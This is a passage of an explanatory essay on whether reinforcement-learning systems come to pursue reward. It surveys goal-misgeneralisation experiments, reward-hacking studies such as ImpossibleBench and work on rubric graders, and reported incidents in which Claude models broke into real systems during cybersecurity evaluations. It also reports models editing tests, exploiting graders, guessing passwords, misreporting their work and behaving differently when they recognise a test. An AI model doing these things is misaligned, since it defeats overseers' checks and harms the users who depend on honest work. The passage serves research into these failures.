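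Language models raise a further difficulty, which Turner acknowledged and left open. His account depends on which thoughts occur while a system is earning reward. For example, someone who eats pizza because they think "this pizza is going to be so rewarding" may come to care about reward. A robot with random initial weights has no thoughts about reward, but a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about tests, graders and training before it receives its first reward. If it sometimes works out what a grader will score highly, and does better as a result, policy-gradient updates will make it do so more often, and Turner's account then predicts that it will come to seek reward.

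Turner thinks people are the best evidence that a learner can value reward, because some care about it strongly and many care about it a little. He thinks most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure, unless they were very hungry. He expects capable agents to have a similar, secondary interest in reward.

### Wanting what came before reward

Byrnes is concerned with a learner that plans ahead because its programmers built it to. It has a world model, which predicts what will happen, and a *value function*, which estimates how much reward will follow. Write V(x) for the estimate in situation x. When the agent moves from x to a new situation x′ and receives a reward r, a standard method called temporal-difference learning computes the error in its estimate,

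δ = r + γV(x′) − V(x),

where γ again makes later rewards count for less, and then moves V(x) a little way towards correcting it. To choose a plan, the agent imagines the results and picks the plan to which the value function gives the highest score. It cannot ask the real reward function how a plan would score, because it learns about reward only by receiving it.

Byrnes describes a system trained on reward as an agent with desires (the value function) plus a little demon that edits them (the update rule). Suppose the agent scores a scenario at 10 points, but the reward is −5 when it happens. The demon then lowers the desirability of something, but it doesn't understand the world or the reward function, so it may simply pick whatever the agent was thinking about at the time. The agent and demon together tend towards higher reward, while the agent alone pursues the things its value function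 has come to favour.

Whether reward becomes one of those things depends partly on the order of learning. A child finds out early that eating candy predicts a certain reward, and learns years later that certain signals in the brain predict it too. If the two concepts share the credit, the error is roughly

δ = r − (V_candy + V_signal).

With r equal to 1 and V_candy already at 1, the error is zero, so V_signal stays at zero. Byrnes calls this "finders keepers", and psychologists call it blocking. The reward signal's timing may also limit the value it gains, if credit goes mainly to things that come slightly before the error. On the other hand, the update rule may be biased towards simple functions of sensory input, such as "the number I receive".

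Blocking offers protection only while the earlier concept predicts reward correctly. When User2 mistakenly rewarded a scarf, a learner that wanted strawberries would have had a new prediction error, and some of the credit for the reward could have gone to the button. Mistakes in the reward process therefore matter here too, but they change the agent's desires, whereas in Cohen's argument they changed its beliefs.

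Byrnes distinguishes a "weak wireheading drive", wanting more reward other things being equal, from a strong one, wanting only reward. He thinks the weak kind is more likely, because food, friendship and everything else on the agent's mind also get credit for the reward. He says a robot "might or might not want to" grab a remote control that delivered its reward.

Addictive drugs show how far desires and reward can diverge. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes observes that many people avoid a drug because they do not want to become addicted. Their brain's reward function would score the drug highly, but their value function gives the plan of taking it a low score, and the value function determines what they do. Some people even alter the reward, as when an alcoholic takes disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant. Such a change seems admirable in a person, but it is a problem for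 a programmer whose system edits the reward function that the programmer wrote. The reward function can correct the value function only after the system has carried out a plan, which is too late if the plan was to escape or to rewrite the reward function.

More training brings a system's desires closer to the reward function, which is not always an improvement. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes describes two opposite dangers. An *over-sculpted* system's desires match the reward function so closely that they include its mistakes. If human feedback counts towards reward, such a system may come to favour kidnapping people's families to force them to give good feedback. In an *under-sculpted* system, the adjustment of desires stopped too early or the system itself prevented it, so the system keeps whatever desires it had at that point. Byrnes associates specification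 gaming with over-sculpting and goal misgeneralisation with under-sculpting.

Byrnes doubts that a system will learn the intended goal early and the loopholes late, an order that would let designers stop the updates in between. "Don't get caught being misleading" is no more complicated than "don't be misleading", since both require a model of what the other person believes. He expects a system to learn the first rule sooner, because it is directly connected to something visible, the other person getting annoyed. In that case, the system would have the wrong desire from the start.

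Stopping the updates also leaves a system with concepts that were never tested on unfamiliar cases. A system that wants people to flourish might have to decide whether to talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith, when some associations of "flourishing" support doing so and others count against it. People settle such questions by consulting their own moral reactions, which the system may lack. One reader objected in the comments that models like Claude Opus can already reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions they acquired in training. The severity of the problem therefore depends on how reliable those intuitions are in cases unlike anything in the training data, which neither side has settled.

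### Coins, shields and bad guides

The best-known experiments on what reward teaches used small agents in video games. In one game, CoinRun, the agent earned a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that the layouts changed constantly during training, while the coin stayed against a wall at the end of the level. Once the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ran past it, still skilfully dodging enemies and obstacles on its way to the end. Further tests suggested that it had learned to move right rather than to look for the wall.

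When the experimenters placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often, and more randomisation helped further. Even the agent trained without any misplaced coins collected them somewhat more often than an agent that couldn't see them would have by accident. The experiments also found that two components of the same agent had learned different things. The "actor", which chooses the actions, had learned a direction, while the "critic", which estimates how much reward will follow and so corresponds to Byrnes's value function, had come to associate value with a location. The actor alone controlled the agent's behaviour. If the agent had planned by consulting its critic, as Byrnes's learner does, it might have ended up somewhere else.

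Another of these experiments separated colour from shape. The agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. In 102 trials, leaving out those where the red line blocked the way to the gem, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time. The training reward did not favour colour over shape, so the preference came from the network and the learning algorithm.

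Shah and colleagues report a case in which the agent could observe its past reward. It had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it shared its 3D world with an expert bot that knew the order, so following the bot worked well. The experimenters then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway and was penalised repeatedly, although it could have used its past reward to tell that it should stop. It would have scored better by standing still. When the experimenters instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent, which was a failure of ability rather than aim.

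In their Monster Gridworld, an agent pursued something that had never earned it a reward. It gained 1 point for each apple and lost 1 for each collision with a monster. Shields earned no points but destroyed a monster on contact. Monsters were nearly always present in the 25-step training episodes, so the agent learned to collect shields. In 200-step tests, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, which meant it collected fewer apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included situations without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

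These results support Turner and Byrnes on one point, that a correct reward does not guarantee an agent that aims at it. In every case, an agent that aimed at reward would have done what the designers wanted by fetching the coin, leaving the anti-expert or eating the apples. But the experiments provide little evidence about whether capable systems will seek reward. The agents were small networks trained from scratch, with no knowledge of training or graders, and most of them could not observe their reward. The anti-expert case is the most informative because the agent could see its reward, but following the bot had worked well for it throughout training.

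Results from later work on larger systems are less uniform. *Physics of RL* reports that its author and colleagues had seen language models reason about seeking reward when nobody had set out to produce this. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) taught versions of OpenAI's o3 new beliefs about what their grader wanted, and found that versions from later in training sided with the grader more often. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same approach on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect.

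### Why variety may favour reward-seeking

Whether training produces a reward-seeker may depend on measurable features of the training. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a way to measure them. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, tracks how often a model shows a trait and breaks down the change during training into separate pressures. The researchers tested it on different training set-ups and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

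An earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* arrives at a similar prediction and makes the reasons easy to follow. It sorts each attempt at a task into those where the system reasons about how to get reward and those where it relies on a local skill, such as a trick for one kind of puzzle. The core of the model resembles the replicator equation, which biologists use for competing variants in a population:

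dp/dt = p(1 − p)(A − B).

Here p is the share of attempts that involve reward-seeking, A is their average reward, and B is the average reward of the rest. If A is greater than B, reward-seeking spreads, slowly at first because p(1 − p) is about 0.01 when p is 1% and 0.25 when p is 50%. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls a related effect "rich-get-richer" and uses it to illustrate how much the outcome can depend on the model's habits before reinforcement learning begins.

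The toy model adds complications to this equation. A and B rise with practice, and each skill improves faster the more often the system uses it. Three quantities then matter:

- The *skill gap* is how much better reward-seeking does than the local skill at the start.
- *Learnability* is how fast each skill improves with practice.
- *Transfer* is how much training in one environment changes behaviour in the others.

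Reward-seeking wins in a single environment if it starts with an advantage and the local skill does not catch up too quickly. It can also win without that advantage if its skill improves fast enough. A reward-seeker has to work out what earns reward before it can act, so a local skill may well be quicker to learn in many narrow tasks.

Transfer becomes decisive when there are many environments, because each local trick gets less practice while a strategy that transfers loses much less. Suppose there is enough computing for 1,000 updates. In a single environment, the local trick and reward-seeking can each benefit from all of them. If the same updates are spread over 100 environments, a trick that works in only one environment benefits from 10. If half the effect of each update to reward-seeking carries over to every other environment, reward-seeking benefits from the equivalent of 10 + 0.5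 × 990 = 505. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why holding the computing fixed matters.

In simulations with *Physics of RL*'s model, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training was varied enough. The boundary between the cases where it dominated and those where it didn't was roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. The author assumed that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local skills do. They also assumed that improving a local skill does not improve the reward-seeking version of it, which they consider unrealistic.

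Reward-seeking is not the only strategy that transfers, so this result is not worrying by itself. Arithmetic also transfers, as one reader of the post noted, and so, more importantly, does working out what the user wants and doing it. Variety gives that strategy the same advantage over local tricks as it gives reward-seeking, and the two earn the same reward when the grading is accurate. Which of them wins then depends on how common each was at the start and on how often the tests and graders make mistakes that reward-seeking can exploit. A designer therefore needs accurate grading as well as varied environments. Randomising the coin's position helped because the reward remained correct wherever the coin was.

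In the comments on *Physics of RL*, Byrnes asked whether its distinction matches the one between good and bad behaviour. He imagined an AI rewarded for a user's heart rate, sleep and steps, which might take control of its reward signal, threaten to kill the user unless they exercise, or suggest helpful routines and encourage the user. The author replied that even the helpful behaviour is consistent with reward-seeking, so the model predicts how a system reasons but not what it will do. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the related point that training constrains a system's motivations less than its actions.

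### Where the predictions differ

The three views mostly agree about ordinary training, where the designers' goal and reward coincide, but they differ on what a system that understands its situation would do when it encounters something new.

| New situation | If it aims at reward | If Turner is right | If Byrnes is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin moves, and the system knows that only the coin earns reward | Fetches the coin | Runs to the end if running right is what training strengthened | Goes to whatever its value function favours, which may be the coin or the place where it used to be |
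| A reward button comes within reach for the first time | Presses it, unless people would notice and switch the system off | Leaves it alone, or guards it so that nobody can change its aims | May want to press it a little, and weighs this against its other desires |
| Training continues with a grader that makes mistakes | Looks for the mistakes and exploits them | Exploits only the kinds of mistake that its past actions happened to hit on | Comes to want the things that the mistakes reward, more so as training goes on |

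The views assume that learners work by different mechanisms, so observing any one of these behaviours would not show what all learners do. The claim that a learner aims at reward holds most clearly for an agent that plans using explicit hypotheses about reward, which few current systems do.

Turner's account best fits model-free agents like the one in CoinRun, particularly if they start without any concept of reward. Byrnes's account fits learners with a built-in planner and a value function over a world model. He thinks the human brain works roughly like this and expects future systems to as well. On his account, the longer such a learner keeps updating its desires, the more closely they match the reward function and the more it behaves like an agent that aims at reward.

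Language models trained on reward do not fit neatly under any of these. They are often trained with policy-gradient methods, as in Turner's account, but they begin reinforcement learning with detailed knowledge of the world, including tests and graders. Researchers increasingly describe them in terms that Turner's essay helped to introduce. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) adopts a definition of a "cognitive pattern" as a computation that influences what an AI does, and the definition's example is Turner's robot grabbing rubbish. In these terms, "find out what the grader checks" is one more pattern that reward can strengthen, as long as it occurs to the model during training and earns more reward than competing patterns.

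## What do language models pursue when a test or a grader stands in for success?

Developers cannot directly measure how good an answer is, so they train language models using substitutes. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes these as feedback from people, feedback from another AI, and automatic checks of the outcome, such as running a program's tests. With each of these, something other than the intended outcome can earn the same score.

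| What assigns the reward | Intended outcome | Rival object |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests, which run the model's code and compare its outputs with a list | Code that does what the user asked | Code that passes |
| A reward model, a network that predicts which answers people prefer | A true and helpful answer | An answer with the features that the network associates with preferred ones |
| A rubric grader, a second language model that applies written criteria | A good answer | An answer that the grader accepts on every criterion |

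With unit tests, the reward is typically 1 if every output matches the expected output and 0 if not. A widely used training method called GRPO has the model attempt each task several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Suppose one of the expected outputs is wrong. Out of eight attempts, seven solve the task as described and fail the tests, while one exploits the tests and passes. The average reward is 0.125, so the exploit scores 0.875 above it and each honest solution scores 0.125 below. Training then makes the exploit more likely and honest solutions less likely.

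With accurate tests, an honest solution and an exploit would both score 1, but the exploit may succeed more often or take less effort. *Countdown-Code* (2026) studied models that could edit both their solution and the test file. Models that could solve the problems by legitimate mathematical reasoning abandoned it for easy exploits.

A reward model learns from comparisons. People read two answers, A and B, and choose one, and developers adjust the network's scores r so that

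P(a person prefers A) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. The network can use any feature that tended to accompany the preferred answers, such as length or a confident tone. *RubricArmor* (2026) recounts the best-known result on this, from Gao and colleagues in 2023. They trained a model against one reward model and measured its answers with another, which stood in for true quality. Beyond a certain point, further training lowered the second score.

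Rubric graders came into use because many questions in medicine or science have no test to run. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the grader's score for an answer y as

J(y) = r_true(y) + B(y) + ε.

r_true is the answer's real quality, B is the total effect of the grader's biases, and ε is random noise. Known biases favor long answers, flattery, and claims that the answer is correct. The noise cancels out over many answers, but the biases do not. If two answers are equally good and one adds a paragraph praising the answer's accuracy, a grader with this bias consistently scores that one higher, and training makes the model add such paragraphs more often. The paper defines reward hacking as training pressure that builds up on B instead of r_true.

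### Tests that contradict the task

An ordinary test result does not show whether code works or only passes the tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made the tests wrong so that they could tell the difference. They used 103 hard algorithm problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and 349 repairs to real software from the SWE-bench benchmark. Each task has one version in which a test requires a wrong output, for example 3 where the correct count is 2, and another with an added test that contradicts an existing one. Nobody can follow the task description and also pass these tests, so the researchers count every pass as cheating. For SWE-bench, they kept only the tasks whose altered tests rejected the original correct repair.

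The models could read and edit the tests and could submit several times, with feedback on failures. Their instructions were to leave the tests alone, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description. GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong test and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one wrong test. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised a test and handled it as a special case.

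More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Models also cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks than on impossible versions of hard ones. Zhong and colleagues suggest that even taking a shortcut in difficult software requires some understanding of it.

The most informative results come from changes to the set-up. All of these use the versions with contradictory tests.

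| What Zhong and colleagues changed | Model and tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced a loose prompt with the strictest one | GPT-5, LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| Replaced a loose prompt with the strictest one | o3, LiveCodeBench | over 85% | 33% |
| Let the model end the run by asking for a human | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
| Let the model end the run by asking for a human | o3, SWE-bench | 49% | 12% |
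| Allowed several submissions instead of one | Average of all models, SWE-bench | 33% | 38% |

The strict prompt and the option to ask for a human did not make the tests any harder to exploit. A model that aimed only to pass them would have had just as much reason to cheat, so GPT-5 evidently had some other aim as well. It may have treated asking for human help as another way to succeed. Its behaviour depended heavily on what the instructions presented as success, but the effect varied by model and benchmark. The option to ask for a human made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1, and on SWE-bench the looser prompt raised GPT-5's cheating rate only from 54% to 66%.

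The loosest prompt told models both to follow the description and to pass all the tests, leaving them to guess which mattered more, so a high cheating rate under that prompt is weak evidence that a model disregarded the user. But GPT-5 and o3 also cheated on more than 85% of tasks under a prompt that asked only for code that met the description. They may have misread the request, or understood it and done something else. Researchers have tried to find out which by asking models whether they followed the user's intent.

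Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but the models did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Zhong and colleagues also had Claude models check the transcripts for cheating. These reviewers caught 86–89% of it on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. One reviewer accepted a model's claim that its code preserved "backward compatibility", even though the code contradicted the task. If developers use a reviewer like this to assign reward, the trained model can learn to exploit the reviewer's mistakes.

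### Answers that satisfy the list

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how far this goes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on thousands of medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. Criterion k carries a weight w_k, and the grader sets g_k to 1 if it judges that the answer meets the criterion and to 0 otherwise. All weights in their data were positive, so the reward was

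R = Σ w_k g_k / Σ w_k.

Suppose a rubric for a question about a painkiller gives 4 points for the usual dose, 3 for the side effects and 3 for advice to see a doctor. An answer with the side effects, the advice and a wrong dose deserves 6 points out of 10, but it gets all 10 if the grader checks only that the answer mentions a dose.

Mahmoud and colleagues compared a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger and more expensive one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies judged the same answers by the same rubrics but played no part in training. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria newly credited by the grader, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

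With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. The training reward kept climbing while the panel's scores levelled off. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise on medical questions under the weak grader.

Before training, the weak grader gave undeserved credit on about 10% of medical criteria, as judged by a majority of the panel. That figure is not directly comparable to the 65%, because it covers all criteria and the 65% covers only new credit. Still, the contrast is a reason not to judge a grader by its average accuracy. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, so an error that is rare in ordinary answers can account for most of a model's later gains.

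The weak grader's errors were giving full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, assuming that the answer had made a point it never stated, and accepting a passage merely because it was on roughly the right topic. The strong grader made about a seventh as many errors, in nearly the same proportions.

The training reward did not reveal the problem, because under the weak grader it was highest at or near the end of training, after the panel's score had peaked. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no outside judges. They show the model the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how much less probable the same answers are when the model sees only the question. This gap narrows as the model learns to satisfy the rubric without seeing it. The measure tracked the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. Developers can use it to decide when to stop training,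 but it doesn't show what the model has begun to pursue instead.

A better grader corrects the reward process, but the reward specification can still be wrong. After a model was trained on medical questions with the strong grader, the panel preferred its answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when judging without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the untrained model for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

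The rubrics' weighting may explain this. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a piece of formatting, while less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead or ramble. During training, answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

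Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational because they did not retrain with different weights. They also ran each configuration only once, and their judges are language models that may share the graders' blind spots. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), another study of medical and science rubrics, reports a similar pattern, in which the model learned to satisfy its training judge without writing better responses.

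A model could get these results without having learned that a grader exists, because a habit of writing long, comprehensive answers would produce the same scores. The experiments therefore show more clearly what training rewarded than what goal the model learned.

### Does the habit spread?

A model that learns to exploit its tests may also behave differently in settings unrelated to testing. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. Whether it happens became a pressing question in July 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations.

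Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers four incidents in which models had to retrieve secret text from a fictional target. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, then used credentials leaked by one of the systems that installed it. Anthropic attributes the incidents to biased reasoning about whether the environment was real and to recklessness in pursuing the task. It found no sign that any model had goals beyond the exercise, and the models did not conceal what they had done.

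In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues deliberately trained a model called Hacker-Opus in environments that it could exploit. The version they started from never carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, and they consider reward hacking a plausible cause of the misalignment behind the incidents. According to the software company MindStudio's account of the study, Hacker-Opus was often willing to misbehave even when it believed its environment was real.

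Anthropic's own search through its training data gives this explanation less support. The search found no single root cause, and although some transcripts from reinforcement learning contained biased reasoning, the behaviour did not become more common as training went on. This is compatible with the Hacker-Opus finding, because Hacker-Opus's training rewarded far more exploits than an ordinary model's would, and because recklessness could spread without biased reasoning.

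Comparing one model before and after training also doesn't show how much of the change came from the exploits and how much from the rest of the training. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) addresses this by training models on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests that they can exploit, and training control models in the same environment with the loopholes closed. The paper is mainly about preventing emergent misalignment. Before the training on coding problems, the researchers gave models about 56,000 invented documents that portrayed reward hacking as compatible with being aligned, but this did not protect them.

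It is still unclear how far such effects extend beyond programming. *Countdown-Code* covers only models that can edit their own tests, and describes generalisation beyond code as an open question.

### How often it happens in training

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model that differ in their safeguards, gives the most detailed recent figures. Anthropic used another Claude model to look for training episodes in which the model tried to obtain answers or hidden tests from outside the task's materials. In a large family of coding environments, earlier models from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Fable 5 earned reward this way in 0.12% to 0.44% of episodes, compared with about 0.06% for Mythos 5.1.

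Attempts to cheat were far more common than rewarded cheating. In the environments that Mythos 5.1 shared with other recent models, the classifier flagged attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes, with Mythos 5.1 lowest. Some of these may be innocent, since looking outside the task's materials is not always wrong. The gap between attempts and successes suggests that rewarded cheating was rare in large part because of the environments. The rate of rewarded cheating measures how often training reinforced cheating, whereas the rate of attempts is closer to how often the models were inclined to cheat. Even a 0.06% rate of rewarded cheating would mean 600 rewarded exploits in a million episodes.

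Models have also become more honest about their work. In a shared set of environments, Claude Opus 4.6 ended 0.59% of episodes with a report that clearly contradicted what it had done, compared with 0.18% for Mythos 5.1.

In training on computer use, where a model operates a graphical desktop, a small fraction of tasks began at a login screen for which the model had no password, and training rewarded guessing one. Anthropic then tested its models on other desktop tasks with the same obstacle. Every production Claude model tried to get past the login in every attempt, and Mythos 5.1 took more drastic measures in about 20% of attempts. Since older models also tried to get past the login, the faulty tasks in this run cannot be the whole explanation. About half of the computer-use environments rewarded exploits or left room for them, and Anthropic removed those from future runs. Its earlier checks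 had missed many of the loopholes because they relied on weaker models.

Cheating rates on deliberately impossible tasks have also fallen. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, compared with 45% for Claude Opus 4.6. When a prompt told the models not to cheat, the rates were 20% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. These problems differ from those in *ImpossibleBench*, so the figures can't be compared directly with the 2025 results, although the newer Claude models were already cheating less in that study.

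Models may also behave better because they recognise a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. In Anthropic's audits, interpretability tools linked a model's internal recognition of being tested to at least one of its choices in 35% of transcripts for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for the newer Mythos 5.2. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites these figures and objects that Anthropic says little about whether this recognition makes models behave better or worse. A falling rate of cheating on tests is therefore weaker evidence about ordinary use than it seems.

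### Unintended solutions or a wish for reward

Turner claims that training on reward does not usually produce systems that primarily value reward. Models that exploit their tests do not by themselves refute this. Writing code that fits only the tests is specification gaming, but it does not make a model a reward optimiser in Turner's sense, one that would give up the task for the reward. Turner thinks the phrase "reward hacking" has confused the issue, because people use it both for specification gaming and for trying to raise the reward signal for its own sake.

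On this view, the best evidence comes from models that can change the reward itself. Zhong and colleagues cite an experiment by Denison and colleagues (2024), who trained models on simple tasks that they could game and then gave them harder ones. Some models then modified their own reward function, but in far less than 1% of roughly 33,000 trials. Turner takes the low rate as support for his view, though it could also mean that the models rarely identified the option, or that they predicted someone would object.

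What models write in their reasoning may not show what they pursue. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that agents reason explicitly about fooling the grader. It also quotes Kunvar Thaman's finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, which Thaman takes as a sign that models often present exploits as legitimate problem-solving. Turner doubts that such statements settle the question. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do this" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating what it has read about how AIs think. It may also be pursuing reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake.

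Anthropic measured how often Mythos 5.1 showed *grader awareness*, meaning reasoning about a grader that the prompt never mentioned. Most of the long coding episodes already contained such reasoning at the start of reinforcement learning, and the rate hardly rose afterwards. Anthropic does not think that it led to gaming in most cases. Its early appearance still matters for Turner's argument, because it fits the worry that language models already have a concept of reward when this training begins. Partly because of that worry, Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously.

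Other researchers reply that there is little practical difference between a model that pursues the reward number and one that does whatever the grader would score highly. Both cause nearly the same trouble, except in the rare situation where the model can access that number. Many models receive no reward once they are in use. When these researchers say that a model "wants reward", they often mean only that it does what an intact reward process would score well.

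What a model pursues affects which safeguards developers need. If it pursues the recorded reward itself, the security of the computer that stores the reward becomes critical. If it pursues the grader's acceptance, more accurate grading will improve its behaviour, at least where it expects to be graded. If it has only acquired a habit of exploiting tests, the habit may persist after developers fix the tests. Future models may also keep learning from reward while in use, so a model that pursues reward would still have reward to seek after deployment.

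Researchers can tell these targets apart only in situations where the targets lead to different behaviour. Suppose the model understands each situation below.

| What the model pursues | The usual exploit no longer scores, but honest work does | Nobody will grade the attempt | It can set its own score and leave the task undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user asked for | Works honestly | Works honestly | Works honestly |
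| A trick that training strengthened | Uses the exploit | Uses the exploit | Uses the exploit |
| Whatever the grader accepts | Works honestly | Follows its other aims or habits | Produces work that the grader accepts |
| The reward number | Works honestly | Follows its other aims or habits | Sets the score |

Most of the experiments on exploiting tests do not include these situations. GPT-5's response to a stricter prompt in *ImpossibleBench* is evidence that it was not simply repeating a fixed trick, but it may have been trying to do what the user asked or guessing what the grader would accept. Højmark and colleagues came closer to isolating the grader's influence by teaching models that the grader's criteria differed from what the user wanted. A more extreme possibility is that a model tries to increase its reward beyond the current task. According to MindStudio, Anthropic found no evidence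 that Hacker-Opus did this, but a model that doesn't could still seek reward within each task.

Turner has said he would change his mind if a model chose a higher reward signal over completing the task in more than 70% of cases, across varied tasks, and also tried to influence the signal itself. The behaviour would have to come from standard training, without instructions to maximise reward or demonstrations of doing so. This is a demanding standard, and a model that always tried to satisfy its grader but never tried to influence the reward signal would not meet it.

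## When is a failure an error of belief, and when an error of attitude?

A system makes an *error of belief* when it aims at what its designers intended but is wrong about what that is or how to reach it. It makes an *error of attitude* when it aims at something else, regardless of what it knows. A model that writes code to pass the tests, when the user needed code that works, may have misunderstood the user, or it may have understood and done something else. Both errors can produce the same code, but they need different repairs, because new information can correct a false belief and will usually leave an aim unchanged.

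Christiano (2018) gives a simple example in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*. An assistant thinks that H, the person it works for, likes apples, so it buys some, but H prefers oranges. Christiano calls an AI aligned with H if it is "trying to do what H wants it to do", and he means this de dicto. The assistant is trying to do whatever fits the description "what H wants", so it counts as aligned. A de re reading of the definition would exclude it, because it is trying to buy apples and H doesn't want apples.

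Christiano prefers the de dicto reading because it separates an assistant's motives from its knowledge and ability. If the assistant learned everything about H's tastes, it would do the shopping better without becoming any more aligned. He grants that a broader definition would be defensible, but it would include many other problems that he considers much less urgent and likely to need quite different techniques. An AI that is aligned in his sense can still misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, or even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one.

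One objection is that a bad enough mistake does as much harm as a bad aim. A commenter on the post argued that most people would call an assistant that correctly brings oranges more reliable, and worried that people would mistake optimism about "alignment" in the narrow sense for optimism about how AI will turn out. Christiano replied that no workable definition could exclude every harmful subgoal, since avoiding them all would require perfect knowledge of the world.

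Trying to do what H wants gives some protection, because it includes deciding sensibly when to ask. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the right fruit is worth 10 to H, the wrong fruit is worth 0, and an interruption is worth -1. An assistant that is 80% sure H wants apples expects 8 from buying them at once and 9 from asking first, so it asks. At 95% it expects 9.5 from buying at once and still 9 from asking, so it doesn't ask. If the right choice were worth 10,000 and an interruption were still worth -1, it would ask even at 99.9%. But better motives would not help an overconfident assistant that is 95% sure when it is right only half the time, because it would still buy the fruit without asking and be wrong just as often.

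### A shopping list and a detective

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), imagined a man shopping from a list his wife gave him while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The list and the detective's record should both match what is in the basket. If the record doesn't match, it is wrong, and the detective can correct it. If the list doesn't match, the man has made a mistake in what he did. If he bought margarine when butter was on the list, he can't fix his mistake by changing the list.

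Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief is supposed to fit the world, like the detective's record, while the world is supposed to come to fit a desire or an intention, as the basket should come to match the shopper's list. A system that tampers with its reward is like a shopper who rewrites the list to match the basket.

The apple-buyer believed that H wanted apples when H wanted oranges, and it bought what it meant to buy. If it had known that H wanted oranges but picked up apples in bad light, the mistake would have been in the act. An assistant that simply wants apples makes neither mistake. It may know what H prefers, but it buys according to its own preferences, which differ from H's. To classify a wrong purchase, an observer therefore has to know whether the buyer was trying to satisfy H's preferences or its own, and the purchase alone doesn't show this.

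### Reasons inside the system and outside it

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* instead distinguishes *misalignment*, in which an AI knowingly causes harm its developers did not intend, from a *mistake*, in which the AI did not know the harm would follow. Because it is hard to say what a machine knows, the paper replaces knowledge with a criterion about causes. An output is misaligned if it causes harm for *intrinsic reasons* that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor the system could in principle predict, and which must therefore be present in the system or its training. The system need not be able to express the factor in words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small classifier, to detect it in the network's internal activity.

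*Extrinsic reasons* lie in the AI's surroundings. An AI might make a normally funny joke about death to a user who is at a funeral. The paper counts this as a mistake, since nobody told the AI about the funeral. It also counts it as a mistake when an AI took a sarcastic suggestion seriously and advised people to put glue on pizza, but that verdict depends on what was happening inside the model. If a probe had shown that the network registered the sarcasm, the same advice could count as misalignment.

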